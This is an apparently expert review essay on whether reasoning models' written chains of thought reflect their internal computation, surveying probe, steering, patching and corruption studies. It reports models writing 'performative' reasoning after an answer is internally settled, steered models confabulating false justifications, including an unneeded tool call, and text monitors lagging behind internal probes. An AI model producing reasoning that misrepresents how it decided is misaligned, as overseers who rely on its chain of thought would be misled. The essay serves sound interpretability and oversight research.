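A probe on a single token is much less accurate once the reasoning is under way. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, on questions with four options. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of general-knowledge and academic questions, a single-token linear probe predicted R1's final answer 31.85% of the time, averaged over positions in the text, compared with about 28% by chance. An attention probe, which combines the vectors from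 all the tokens so far, reached 87.98%.

In its basic form, an attention probe gives each earlier token $j$ a weight and adds up the weighted vectors:

$$c_i = \sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,W_v h_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot h_j}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{\,q\cdot h_k}}$$

Training sets $q$, which determines the tokens that count most, and $W_v$, which determines what the probe takes from them. A final layer turns $c_i$ into a probability for each option. Boppana and colleagues trained the probe on openings of random length so that it would work at any point in the text.

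The gap between the two probes suggests that the answer can be decoded at some tokens but not at others. That could explain why Esakkiraja and colleagues' single-token probes did worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning and recovered later. They suggest that deliberation introduces uncertainty. But the probe might fail at that point even if the decision had not changed, because the token there could be any word, while the last token of the prompt has the same role in every example.

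An attention probe can keep using early tokens, so its prediction at step 50 may depend on a vector from step 1. Scalena and colleagues used a probe to label each sentence as containing no guess, an intermediate guess or the final one. They limited it to the most recent sentences to avoid mixing early steps with late ones.

To check whether the attention probe was solving the questions itself, Boppana and colleagues also trained an identical probe on random labels. It scored 28.24%, about the same as chance. This control is weaker than it looks, because no probe could predict random labels for new questions, however much computation it did. The results by layer are more convincing evidence that the probe wasn't solving the questions. In R1, it could decode the answer only from about layer 20 onward, although the earlier layers already carried the words of the question. In GPT-OSS, probes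 on the first few layers had some success, so the argument is weaker for that model.

Boppana and colleagues compared the internal answer with the written one using forced answers and a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The monitor read the reasoning so far and predicted which option the model would choose, or abstained if the text showed no clear leaning. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer far more accurately than the monitor from the start. In one example, R1 had to explain the term "New World Order". The probe was over 90% confident of the eventual answer before the reasoning began, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative.

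On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the three methods' accuracies started closer together and rose at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured how much faster the monitor's accuracy rose than the probe's over the text. If both end at about the same accuracy, this is roughly how far ahead the probe started. For R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS the difference between benchmarks was much smaller, with values of 0.435 and 0.227. Boppana and colleagues trained the probes on MMLU-Redux and applied them to GPQA without retraining, which may explain part of the difference between benchmarks. However, the forced answers needed no training and showed the same pattern.

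The head start also depends on how cautious the monitor is. It was instructed not to solve the question and to abstain when in doubt, so it would lag on any text that weighs the options before choosing. Some information about the answers to hard questions was also present at the start. On GPQA, at least one of the probe and the forced answer already matched R1's final choice on about 60% of questions, compared with 44% expected from two independent random guesses.

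Which questions are easy depends on the model. Averaged over the whole text, the best probe predicted the final answer on MMLU-Redux 55% of the time for a distilled version of R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, 73% for one with 32 billion and 88% for R1 itself. The smallest model may need several written steps to reach a fact that R1 recalls in one pass. But some of the difference may arise because the probes' training was unreliable, since most of the probes for the 14-billion-parameter version failed.

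### Where steps have to be chained

Arithmetic problems let researchers control exactly how many dependent steps an answer requires. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) tested nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three worked examples in the prompt showed the models how to write out every step, which for this problem includes "B = 5" and finally "A = 6".

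Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every token, layer and variable. Each learned from 10,000 problems and faced 2,000 others that had no sums in common with the first set, so it could not simply memorise that 2 + 3 is 5. If $\mathrm{acc}(t,\ell,v)$ is the accuracy for variable $v$ at token $t$ and layer $\ell$, the value becomes available at

$$t^{*}(v) = \min\{\,t : \max_{\ell}\,\mathrm{acc}(t,\ell,v) > 0.9\,\}$$

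where $t = 0$ marks the start of the reasoning.

In Qwen2.5-7B, probes on the question predicted A correctly at most 17.9% of the time and B at most 50.5%. During the reasoning, accuracy for both rose to nearly 100%, usually a few tokens before the model wrote the value. Accuracy for A before the reasoning was also low in the other eight models, at 17.8% to 26.0%. It was exactly 17.8% in five of the nine models, which suggests that those probes had learned only to predict the most common digit.

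As expected, values that took more steps to compute were harder to decode before the reasoning was written. In problems with three dependent sums, probes on Qwen2.5-7B predicted the value that needed one sum 50.6% of the time, the value that needed two 22.6%, and the value that needed three 18.1%. The model had apparently made some progress on the first sum while reading the problem, and little or none on the others.

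Kudo and colleagues also added an irrelevant equation, such as C = 4 + 5. Their figures only partly support their suggestion that the model avoids computing values it doesn't need. Before the reasoning was written, the probes predicted the irrelevant C 43.7% of the time and the necessary B 47.7%, so the model seems to have treated them similarly. The difference came later, when the written steps included B but not C.

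Patching supported the view that the model was using what it had written. Kudo and colleagues replaced the model's vectors with those from another problem, one equation and four layers at a time, and checked whether the answer changed to that problem's answer. Replacing vectors in the latter part of the reasoning often had this effect, while replacing vectors in the question had little effect. The 5 in "A = 1 + 5" depended on the vectors at "B = 5" and hardly at all on those at "B = 2 + 3", so the model was probably reading the earlier result rather than recalculating it. However, these tests kept the written text fixed, so they could not detect whether the question influenced the answer by changing the text.

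Xu and colleagues found an even sharper change in parity problems, where the model must decide whether a digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a list. When Qwen3-32B had counted all but the last digit, the reading of the final answer gave the right option a probability of only 0.51, which rose to 0.94 after the last digit. For a smaller model they had trained on these tasks, the probability rose from 0.51 to 0.97. Parity is an extreme case because a single uncounted digit can reverse the answer, so an unfinished count does not help predict it. On problems where partial work rules out some of the options, the answer should emerge more gradually, as it did on GPQA.

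Kudo and colleagues note that the logical deduction results from Cox and colleagues fit this pattern, but they do not fit in every detail. Reasoning improved Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on that task by 24 percentage points, yet its AUC was the highest of the five models at 0.878. Reasoning did not improve Gemma 2 2B's accuracy, and its AUC was the lowest at 0.688. The smaller model's AUC may have been low because the model was close to guessing, and a guess made at the end of the text is hard to predict from the beginning.

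### Work that the model puts off

A network may be able to reach an answer in one pass and still not do so before it starts writing. Kudo and colleagues changed the examples in the prompt so that Qwen2.5-7B would write fewer steps for the same two-step problems:

| What the examples showed | B legible before writing | A legible before writing | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 50.5% | 17.9% | 100% |
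| Results only ("B = 5, A = 6") | 69.7% | 34.8% | 99.5% |
| Answer only ("A = 6") | 69.1% | 40.8% | 77.8% |

The model was right 77.8% of the time when it had to answer immediately, so it could often do both sums without writing them down. But when the examples showed every step, the probes could barely decode A at the end of the question. The model seems to delay computation that it will be able to write out. Even in the answer-only format, most of the computation happened late. The probes' accuracy for A rose from 40.8% to 80.7% over the few tokens between the question and the answer.

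The absence of an early answer is therefore poor evidence that a task requires written reasoning. This also applies to a result from Xu and colleagues. On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B's vectors gave some indication of the answer within the first few tokens of reasoning. On almost all of the 12 tasks, though, that early reading was correct less often than the model's direct answers with reasoning mode switched off. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough impression and not the product of a plan. But the model might have worked out more if it had needed to answer at once.

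Their other readings support the idea that these models plan only a short distance ahead. In the smaller model, each of the next two tokens was among the top five predictions more than half the time, but accuracy fell for later tokens, especially on knowledge questions. The first vectors of the reasoning rarely predicted its length, except on parity, probably because a longer list of digits takes longer to count.

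### Steering towards the other answer

To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues steered along it at every token after the prompt. They compared this with steering along random orthogonal directions of equal length. The probe's direction changed more answers for every model and task. Random directions also changed many answers, up to about half at high strengths, as expected if the model were reduced to guessing. They changed fewer answers in larger models, so the contrast was clearest there.

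The models often wrote reasoning to match the new answer. On a question about sport, one of them wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then gave the answer that the steering favoured. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the reasoning was sound but the conclusion contradicted it. Gemma 2 2B, for example, wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit and then rejected that same statement.

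Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation requires intact reasoning, so the steering had not simply broken the models. Their own counts make this less clear. When a language model classified a random sample of 200 steered texts, it labeled only 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment, while 108 combined a false premise with a conclusion that didn't follow. The steering also continued while the steered model wrote its answer, so it may have acted directly on the choice of "yes" or "no". Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to have edited a decision made before the reasoning.

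Esakkiraja and colleagues steered tool calls in the same way. At the highest strength, steering changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether it encouraged or discouraged a call. Steering with an unrelated direction, taken from true-or-false logic problems, changed none. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control, the unsteered model explained that it couldn't play music. The steered model justified setting the volume to 100, then did so. On one benchmark, two language models acting as judges agreed on how to classify 58 of Qwen3's switches to calling a tool, and they attributed 53 of those to invented facts or user wishes.

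Steering also worked better when Qwen3 reasoned, producing tool calls in 62% of cases on the same benchmark, compared with 29% without reasoning. Part of this effect may have come through the written reasoning, with each invented justification making the call more likely. But a model that reasons writes more tokens, so steering also had more chances to affect the output.

A direction that predicts a model's answer may not change that answer when used for steering. In GPT-OSS 20B, Cox and colleagues could predict the answers to the anachronism questions with an AUC above 0.9, but steering had almost no effect. They suspect that models trained by reinforcement learning depend more on what they write. The steering method may also be unsuited to this model, since Esakkiraja and colleagues excluded it from their steering experiments, saying that its architecture needs a different technique.

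### Changes of mind and early exits

If much of a model's reasoning is performative, its expressions of doubt might be too. Boppana and colleagues used the monitor to mark each step at which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or expressed a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 solutions to MMLU-Redux questions, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. These solutions had 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. The corresponding rates for GPT-OSS were 0.053 and 0.096.

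Expressions of doubt therefore carry some information about the model's internal state. But steadily confident solutions still contained them about half as often as the others. That rate doesn't support the stronger claim in the abstract of *Reasoning Theater*, that these expressions occur almost exclusively in solutions where the probe's prediction shifts a great deal.

Within a solution, the timing of written reconsiderations relative to shifts in the probe's prediction was inconsistent. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large shift as at other times, but this did not hold on GPQA. In GPT-OSS, the written change of mind tended to come before the shift. The results also varied with the size of the window and the threshold for a shift. In some solutions, the two changes happened close together. On one question, the probe predicted an answer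 that was correct for Python 2, then switched at about the point where R1 wrote that the question concerned Python 3.

A reliable early prediction would let a model stop reasoning and skip the remaining text. Boppana and colleagues report in their abstract that this could cut tokens by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy. Their detailed results for R1 give reductions of 68% and 50%, with 97% of the original performance retained on each benchmark. It is unclear why the GPQA figure exceeds the maximum in the abstract. If half the text on GPQA can be dropped with so little loss of performance, the reasoning there is not as consistently necessary as the comparison with the monitor suggests.

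Xu and colleagues had the model skip its reasoning and answer directly if the reading from one of the first five tokens was confident enough. With a strict threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of common-sense questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions, 1.2% of GPQA questions and none of the parity problems. Average accuracy across all the tasks fell by 0.03 percentage points. The proportions follow the expected order of difficulty, but confident early answers were a minority even on the easy tasks.

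### Predicting success without having the answer

Some probes predict whether the model will answer correctly rather than what it will answer. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to do this using vectors from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The models were given problems from three mathematics datasets. Before the models had written anything, the probes were right 60% to 76.4% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, since half the solutions in each test set were correct.

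Predicting success doesn't require already having an answer. A student can recognise a familiar type of exam question and expect to solve it without knowing what the answer will be. Much of the probes' accuracy came from this kind of information. BERT, an older language model that saw only the text of the problem, predicted success with 53.5% to 69.1% accuracy. The probes were more accurate than BERT in all six combinations of model and problem collection, by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points.

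Afzal and colleagues found that on two of the collections, Llama's early vectors resembled its final ones, and they suggest that these vectors may encode the answer as well as the chance of success. But the answers they forced Llama to give before it finished reasoning are evidence against this. The probe was most accurate on olympiad problems, at 76.4%, yet when they stopped Llama 30% of the way through its reasoning on these problems, its answer matched its eventual one in only 21 of 100 cases. In a set where Llama solved half the problems with written reasoning, it solved about 18% without any. For most of the problems Llama went on to solve, the probe was therefore predicting success before Llama could have completed the calculation.

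Probing later in the solution did not always improve the prediction. On AQuA's algebra problems, the accuracy of Llama's probe rose from 60% before the reasoning to 69.4% at the end, but on the olympiad problems it was about 76% at both points. *ChainSearch* (2026) also tracks such predictions throughout the reasoning, in a synthetic search task. It finds that a linear probe can predict from the model's vectors whether the search will eventually succeed and whether one point in it is reachable from another. The paper cautions that the direction a probe finds may not be the best one for steering the model.

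## Whether an early answer shows that the reasoning went unused

If a probe can predict a model's answer before the model has written any reasoning, it is tempting to conclude that the reasoning contributed nothing. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) comes close to this view. It describes written reasoning that is often sound in itself, and a commitment to an answer that "simply precedes and ignores it". The conclusion rests on four premises:

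1. The reading shows the model's own answer.
2. An answer that can be read early is already settled.
3. Text written after the answer is settled does not affect it.
4. Text that does not affect the answer does not reflect the computation that produced it.

The first three imply that the reasoning went unused. Only the further claim that it was unfaithful requires the fourth.

An answer is "settled" here if the model would give it when forced to answer at that point, and would keep giving it throughout the reasoning it normally writes. This definition leaves the second and third premises open to testing. If "settled" meant that no later text could change the answer, the third premise would be true by definition and the second would be very hard to establish.

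### Answers that the wording gives away

A probe will use anything in the vectors that correlates with the answer. Suppose that in a yes-or-no dataset, most questions containing the word "never" have the answer "no". The vectors at the end of the prompt carry information about the question's words, so a probe could score well by detecting "never", even if the network had not begun to compute the answer.

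A text-only baseline guards against this. It is a classifier given only the words of the question and trained to predict the same answers from the same training questions. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's success is no evidence of an internal answer. The nearest published comparisons are of methods for predicting whether a model will be right, not what it will answer. One is Afzal and colleagues' comparison with BERT. In another, *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) compares a probe with a baseline that combines the model's uncertainty about its next token with the length of the text so far. The baseline reached an AUC of at most 0.59, more than 0.21 below the probe at the same point. But it doesn't use the wording of the question, so the result does not rule out cues like the word "never".

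The baseline must also be fairly weak. The network computes the vector at the end of the prompt from the prompt alone, so a powerful enough text classifier could always match the probe by solving the question. Word counts therefore make a better baseline than another large language model. Questions with different answers but nearly identical wording also help, such as the arithmetic problems of Kudo and colleagues, where only the numbers and variables change.

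A defender of the first premise can point out that the probes of Cox and colleagues predicted the models' mistakes as well as their correct answers. A probe that only detected a crude cue in the wording seems unlikely to do that, unless the model relies on the same cue. If the model answers "no" because the question contains "never", the early answer is still the model's own, though poorly founded. Researchers could help distinguish these cases by removing the cue from the question and checking whether the model's answer changes.

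Intermediate-layer analysis sometimes detects relevant information that doesn't appear in the model's answer. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Loffgren and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B sequences of nested brackets and asked for the next closing bracket. Probes recovered the current nesting depth 82% of the time, but the model got none of the problems right.

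### A leaning or a decision

An early reading may show only which answer is most likely. Sampling the same question repeatedly is an easy way to test this, because the vector at the end of the prompt is the same each time. Suppose a model answers B in seven samples out of ten and C in the other three. A probe that predicts B before the reasoning will be right 70% of the time, but the difference between the two outcomes must come from the tokens the model sampled afterwards, so the answer was not settled at the start. Agreement among all ten samples would not prove that it was, since sound reasoning can lead to the same answer every time.

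Dalton's addition problems cast doubt on the second premise, because models could solve them at once but usually not partway through a written solution. In another test on 77 four- and six-digit problems, Dalton gave three training stages of the same model one another's solutions as well as their own. Even 80% of the way through, no pairing of writing and reading models had a stable correct answer in more than 44.4% of solutions. The interruption may itself have lowered these figures, but they show that a correct early answer need not remain the model's preferred output.

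Dalton also found that an analyst can read information from a network without being able to use it to control the answer. Probes could decode the digit carried from one column to the next, but steering along the probes' directions did not change the answer the way a different carry should. A more flexible method, which learned which part of the vector to swap between two problems, produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the earliest of the three versions and 12.5% for the latest. The network may store the carry in a form these methods can't isolate, or the interventions may have been made in the wrong place.

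Forced answers are a useful check on the probe if the model answers immediately. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) finds that some replies contain reasoning even when the prompt asks for only the answer. The accuracy of those replies was within 5.9 percentage points of accuracy with a chain of thought on GSM8K word problems, and within 7.5 points on MATH-500. Counting them as direct answers would make written reasoning look less necessary than it is. Filtering replies by length can miss most of them. On HotpotQA, where the answers are names, a 64-token cut-off caught only 13% of the replies that contained reasoning.

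### Text that checks an answer

A model may have a firm answer and still change it in response to what it writes. Dalton found ten addition problems that the earliest and latest versions of the model could both answer correctly without reasoning, but for which the earliest version had written a wrong solution. Dalton then gave both versions these wrong solutions up to just before the final answer. The earliest version repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems, while the latest repeated it on seven and answered the other three correctly.

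Reasoning can be used without changing the early answer, just as a proofreader can check a document and find no errors. This matters because someone defending the third premise could reply that these texts were unusual, and that in most solutions the reasoning agrees with the early answer and the answer doesn't change. The reasoning counts as used if its check could have changed the answer. If a certain kind of check overturns one early answer in twenty, it was probably used in the other nineteen cases too. If it never overturns one, the early answers may simply have been right, so the analyst has to plant some errors to test whether the check can change an answer.

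Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, planted errors in GPT-OSS-20B's written additions of three-digit numbers and let the model continue. They read 60 of the continuations:

- In 73.3%, the model explicitly noticed the error and corrected it.
- In 13.3%, it reasoned with the error but then gave the correct sum anyway.
- In 10.0%, it added an unnecessary step that brought the calculation back to the correct sum.
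- In 3.3%, it followed the error through to a wrong answer.

The corrections look like genuine checking, but Kang and colleagues caution that they could also be rationalisations by a model that already had the correct sum and wrote whatever would lead back to it. Either way, the planted error affected what the model wrote next, even when the final answer stayed the same.

### Two routes to the same answer

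The fourth premise fails if the network internally carries out the same derivation that it writes down. To add 111 and 435, GPT-OSS-20B might compute 511, 541 and 546 internally and also write those three numbers. If either route is enough to produce 546, deleting the text would leave the answer unchanged, even though the text accurately describes the internal calculation. Kang and colleagues' definitions allow for this, since they leave open whether reasoning with no causal role is faithful.

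Reasoning text that a model did not need for its answer could still accurately describe how the model computed that answer internally. To show this, an analyst would need to find the text's intermediate results in the network before the model writes them. This evidence is needed because models can describe a method they did not use, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained its addition as carrying the one.

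A model can also use its written reasoning when that reasoning doesn't accurately reflect what influenced the answer. Bürger and colleagues give the example of a model that must write out a conversion of a patient's laboratory values into familiar units before it can reach a diagnosis. The patient's age then affects the diagnosis within a single pass, so the model doesn't need the text to take account of age. They therefore distinguish text that is necessary for the answer from text that is necessary for processing a particular influence on it.

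Redundancy can also hide the text's effect in a test. The number 511 appears twice in the written addition, once as the result of one sum and once as the start of the next. When Kang and colleagues changed only the first copy, the next sum changed to match in 9.4% of problems. It did so in 21.1% when they changed only the second copy, and in 100% when they changed both. Either single edit alone would have suggested that the model mostly ignored the number.

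### Corrupting a step and measuring the loss of confidence

Ye and colleagues tested dependence on the text by planting an error in one step, deleting everything after it and measuring the model's confidence in the correct answer. Their measure of confidence is the margin $m$, the score of the correct answer's first token minus the highest score of any other token. The percentage loss is

$$\mathrm{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}$$

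A margin that falls from 4 to 1 gives a loss of 75%. If it falls to −2, so that a wrong token takes the lead, the loss is 150%. If it rises to 6, the loss is −50%. (Ye and colleagues first divide each margin by the typical spread of the model's scores, to make models comparable, but this constant cancels in the ratio.)

They applied the test to three models, with 100 examples per task. The table gives the average loss and the step at which corruption had the largest effect:

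| Task | Steps | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K word problems | 8 | 96.7%, step 6 | 96.1%, step 5 | 61.5%, step 6 |
| Nested brackets | 12 | 3.0%, step 11 | 9.5%, step 11 | 12.5%, step 9 |
| PrOntoQA deductions | 16 | 20.6%, step 16 | 84.3%, step 16 | −52.5%, step 11 |

Ye and colleagues call the step with the largest effect on the answer the "reasoning horizon". They place it 70% to 85% of the way through the chain and conclude that later steps have little or negative effect. If correct, this would support the third premise for the last part of the text. But the figures in the table range from 63% to 100%, and only three of the nine fall between 70% and 85%. The position of the largest effect also doesn't show that later steps have little effect, and in two cases the largest effect is at the last step, so there are no later steps.

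Corrupting step 3 also deletes steps 4 to 8, so the loss combines the effects of the error and the missing text. A small loss at a late step may mean that the model ignored that step, or that the earlier steps were already enough, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge.

Gemma's negative result on PrOntoQA does not show that the model ignored its reasoning. The model was 99% accurate, and corrupting and shortening its reasoning made it more confident of the correct answer. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign of after-the-fact rationalisation. But the original reasoning still affected the model, since it left the model less confident than the altered version did.

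Late peaks could also occur simply because the text often states the answer near the end. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave Qwen 2.5-3B worked solutions to GSM8K problems and corrupted the first, middle or last third. Corrupting the last third cut accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting either of the others did not reduce accuracy. The solutions ended with a sentence such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia removed only that sentence, corrupting the last third cut accuracy from 96% to just 92%, so the earlier drop mostly reflected where the answer was written.

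In another experiment, Qwen3-8B gave the correct answer 35.3% of the time when the steps were correct but the final sentence was wrong, and 98.7% of the time when the steps were corrupted but the final sentence was correct. The final sentence's influence seems to depend on the model. Qwen 2.5-7B always followed a wrong final sentence, while Qwen 2.5-32B did so only 1% of the time. It may also depend on the task, since *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) finds that deleting such sentences from reasoning about LogiQA's logic puzzles lowered accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

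In Garcia's results, Qwen 2.5-3B needed the solution as a whole but could largely do without any one part. Given only the question, it was right 6% of the time. With the solution's final sentence removed, corrupting any single third lowered accuracy by at most 6.3 points. That small drop doesn't show that the steps don't matter. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) proposes a partial remedy, altering the numbers in the surrounding steps as well as in the step under test. A step that serves as a backup may have a visible effect only when the other route to the answer is broken.

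Garcia recommends three checks for any corruption test: measure accuracy from the question alone, record where the text states the answer, and corrupt every position. The first check matters most for the claim that reasoning went unused. If a model can answer from the question alone, its resistance to corrupted text shows that it can do without the written reasoning, but not whether it normally does.

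### Whether the computation passes through the text

Patching can test the route more directly. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, ran a model on the same question with and without written reasoning. At one layer at a time, they replaced the vectors at the reasoning tokens with vectors from the run without reasoning, and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning. If the two drops at layer $\ell$ are $\Delta^{\text{text}}_\ell$ and $\Delta^{\text{control}}_\ell$, their CoT Mediation Index is

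$$\mathrm{CMI}_\ell = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \Delta^{\text{text}}_\ell - \Delta^{\text{control}}_\ell\big)}{\Delta^{\text{text}}_\ell + \Delta^{\text{control}}_\ell}$$

apart from some safeguards against very small drops. Drops of 0.6 and 0.2 give an index of 0.5. An index of 0 is meant to indicate that the computation bypassed the text.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that call for general knowledge, most models had a positive index at only some layers. Phi-4-mini-reasoning averaged 0.082 across its layers, while the much larger phi-4, which was not specially trained for reasoning, averaged 0.0065. Qwen3-8B had a positive average at only one of its 36 layers, and Qwen3-4B at none. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not make a model rely more on its written reasoning. Their table gives identical results for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, so at least one of those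 rows is probably an error. The broad contrast does not depend on either row.

An index of zero at one layer is weak evidence of a bypass. Suppose attention at layer 10 copies the needed information from the written "13" to the token just before the answer. Replacing the vector at "13" at layer 20 will then change nothing, even though the answer depended on that number. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also warn that a low value may mean only that the information has already left the reasoning tokens. The lowest layers are more informative because replacing the vectors there is nearly the same as replacing the words, and the information has had no chance to move.

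Another difficulty is that the random control tokens can include words of the question, and patching those may have a large effect. If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 0.5 and patching the control tokens lowers it by 0.6, the index is 0 even though the reasoning had a substantial effect. Because the index compares the reasoning with the rest of the prompt, analysts should also report the two drops separately.

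On GSM8K, problems that needed more computation tended to have a higher index. This fits the probe results, where answers that took several dependent steps were harder to read early.

### Moving a vector from the reasoning into a direct answer

Patching can also copy vectors from a run with written reasoning into a run without it. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B solve GSM8K problems with written reasoning and saved its vectors. They then told the model to give only the answer. At the last token of that prompt, they replaced the vector with one from a single reasoning token at the same layer and let the model continue.

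Llama's accuracy was 8.7% when it answered directly and 84.6% with reasoning. For 99.5% of the problems, including almost all those the model had got wrong in its original reasoning, at least one patch led to the correct answer. At least one success per problem is weak evidence that the solution was present in the vectors all along. In a check on 100 problems, about 65,000 patches succeeded, or about 650 per problem. The average success rate of a patch ranged from 18.2% to 32.7% depending on the layer.

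Some of those successes depended little on the vector's content. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still led to the correct answer. A disturbance alone may make the model disregard the instruction and start reasoning.

When a patch led the model to write out full reasoning, its answer was correct 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when the patch led to a bare answer and 8.7% without any patch. Most successful vectors therefore seem to have worked by helping the model begin a new derivation rather than by containing the finished answer. In effect, patching gave the model many more attempts at the problems it had first got wrong.

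The success rates at different positions in the text fit this explanation. Vectors from the first quarter of the reasoning succeeded 33.6% of the time, and those from the last quarter 22.0%. But when patching produced only a bare answer, the first quarter succeeded less often than the last, at 9.1% versus 15.3%. Early vectors were better at starting a derivation, and late ones were somewhat better at supplying an answer. On these problems, an early vector that leads to the correct answer is not evidence that the text between it and the answer was unnecessary, because the model usually had to write new text to replace it.

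In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (2026), Chen, Plaat and van Stein used sparse autoencoders to transfer only parts of a vector. These small trained networks rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features, which are learned directions from a large dictionary. Moving features from a reasoning prompt into a plain one made Pythia-2.8B more confident of the correct answer, but had no reliable effect in Pythia-70M. They conclude that a chain of thought makes reasoning more faithful in sufficiently large models. However, their reasoning prompt differed from the plain one by including three worked examples, and they took the vectors at the end of the prompt. The test therefore measures how the examples affected the network before it wrote any reasoning of its own, and it covers only layer 2.

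### The verdict depends on the layer

The choice of layer can reverse the result of a patching test. The clearest example from Kang and colleagues is the step "511 + 30 = 541". When they changed the second 511 in the text to another number, the model wrote the matching wrong sum in only 21.1% of the 256 problems, which suggests that it made little use of the written number. They then left the text unchanged and patched the vector at that token, one layer at a time. Patching at layers 5 to 19 usually produced the matching wrong sum, while at earlier or later layers the model usually still wrote 541.

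An analyst who tested only layer 10 would have concluded that the model was using the step, but one who tested only layer 2 or only layer 22 would have concluded that the step was mostly unused.

The failures in the early and late layers probably have different causes. A patch in a late layer may come after information from the number has already reached other tokens, as with the index in *Bypassing the Rationale*. For the early layers, Kang and colleagues propose that the network detects the inconsistency and shifts its attention away from the faulty number. If so, the test changes the dependence it is meant to measure.

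They tested this by controlling the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws from the others. They recorded the weights on 20 other addition problems without errors, then imposed them while the model processed the altered text. The rate of matching wrong sums rose from 21.1% to 73.3%. With weights recorded from problems with planted errors, the rate was 14.7%, so fixing the weights alone did not cause the rise.

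Forcing the network to use borrowed attention weights is artificial, and would not by itself establish what happens in an ordinary run. But the 100% rate when both copies of 511 were changed supports the same conclusion without any interference with attention. The model uses the written number when the text is consistent from one line to the next, but seems to rely partly on its own estimate of the number when the copies disagree. So the model has two ways to reach the sum at this step, and the test result depends on which one the test disturbs.

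It is unclear how widely this applies. Kang and colleagues report the layer pattern for one step of one simple task, and the pattern was less clear in most other steps. GPT-OSS-20B could probably do these additions without writing anything, so a second route to the answer is more likely here than on a problem it can solve only by writing out the steps.

A different kind of test also varies sharply between layers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, had five models answer each question directly and after reasoning, and kept the questions on which the two answers agreed. Using a sparse autoencoder, they identified the features that were active at the answer position in both runs. They removed those shared features from the direct run and measured the drop in the probability of the answer:

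$$\Delta p = P(\text{answer}) - P(\text{answer after removing the shared features})$$

They treat a large drop as evidence of faithfulness, because it means the concepts active after the reasoning also support the direct answer. Removing the same number of features from outside the shared set had almost no effect.

In Llama-3.1-8B, $\Delta p$ differed by as much as 0.3 between neighbouring layers. On LogiQA it was high at layers 18 to 20 and 23 to 25 and much lower at some others. The Qwen3 models had high values across most layers, with a dip around 44% of the way through the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 23% of the way through the 8-billion-parameter one. A fixed rule such as "test the middle layer" would therefore measure the smaller model near its lowest point and miss the dip in the larger one.

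Wang and colleagues recommend reporting either the highest value or the average across layers. But the highest of 32 noisy values will be large even if most layers show little effect, and an average can hide a strong effect confined to a few layers. Reporting the value for every layer avoids having to choose.

$\Delta p$ has a more basic problem as a test of whether reasoning went unused. A model that ignored its text completely and worked out the answer from the question in both runs would get a high score, because the runs would share most of their features and removing those features would destroy the direct answer. $\Delta p$ is better suited to the fourth premise, since it measures overlap between the computation with text and the computation without it. Even there, it compares only the vectors at the answer position, and Wang and colleagues found that some of the important shared concepts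 never appeared in the written reasoning.

Searching many layers also makes it easy to find an effect by chance. Dalton tried patches at 31 layer boundaries, with three different lengths of text, on 16 addition problems, and kept the most promising combinations. On 64 new problems, the best combination no longer moved the model towards the predicted digit. Analysts should therefore choose the layer on one set of questions and report the result on another. This also applies to null results, because a null result from a layer chosen for its lack of effect is equally weak evidence.

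### What would justify calling reasoning unused

A convincing case that the reasoning went unused would first have to show that the model had settled on an answer early. The probe should predict the model's final answer better than a weak text-only baseline does. The model should also give the predicted answer when forced to answer at that point, and reach it almost every time it regenerates its reasoning from there.

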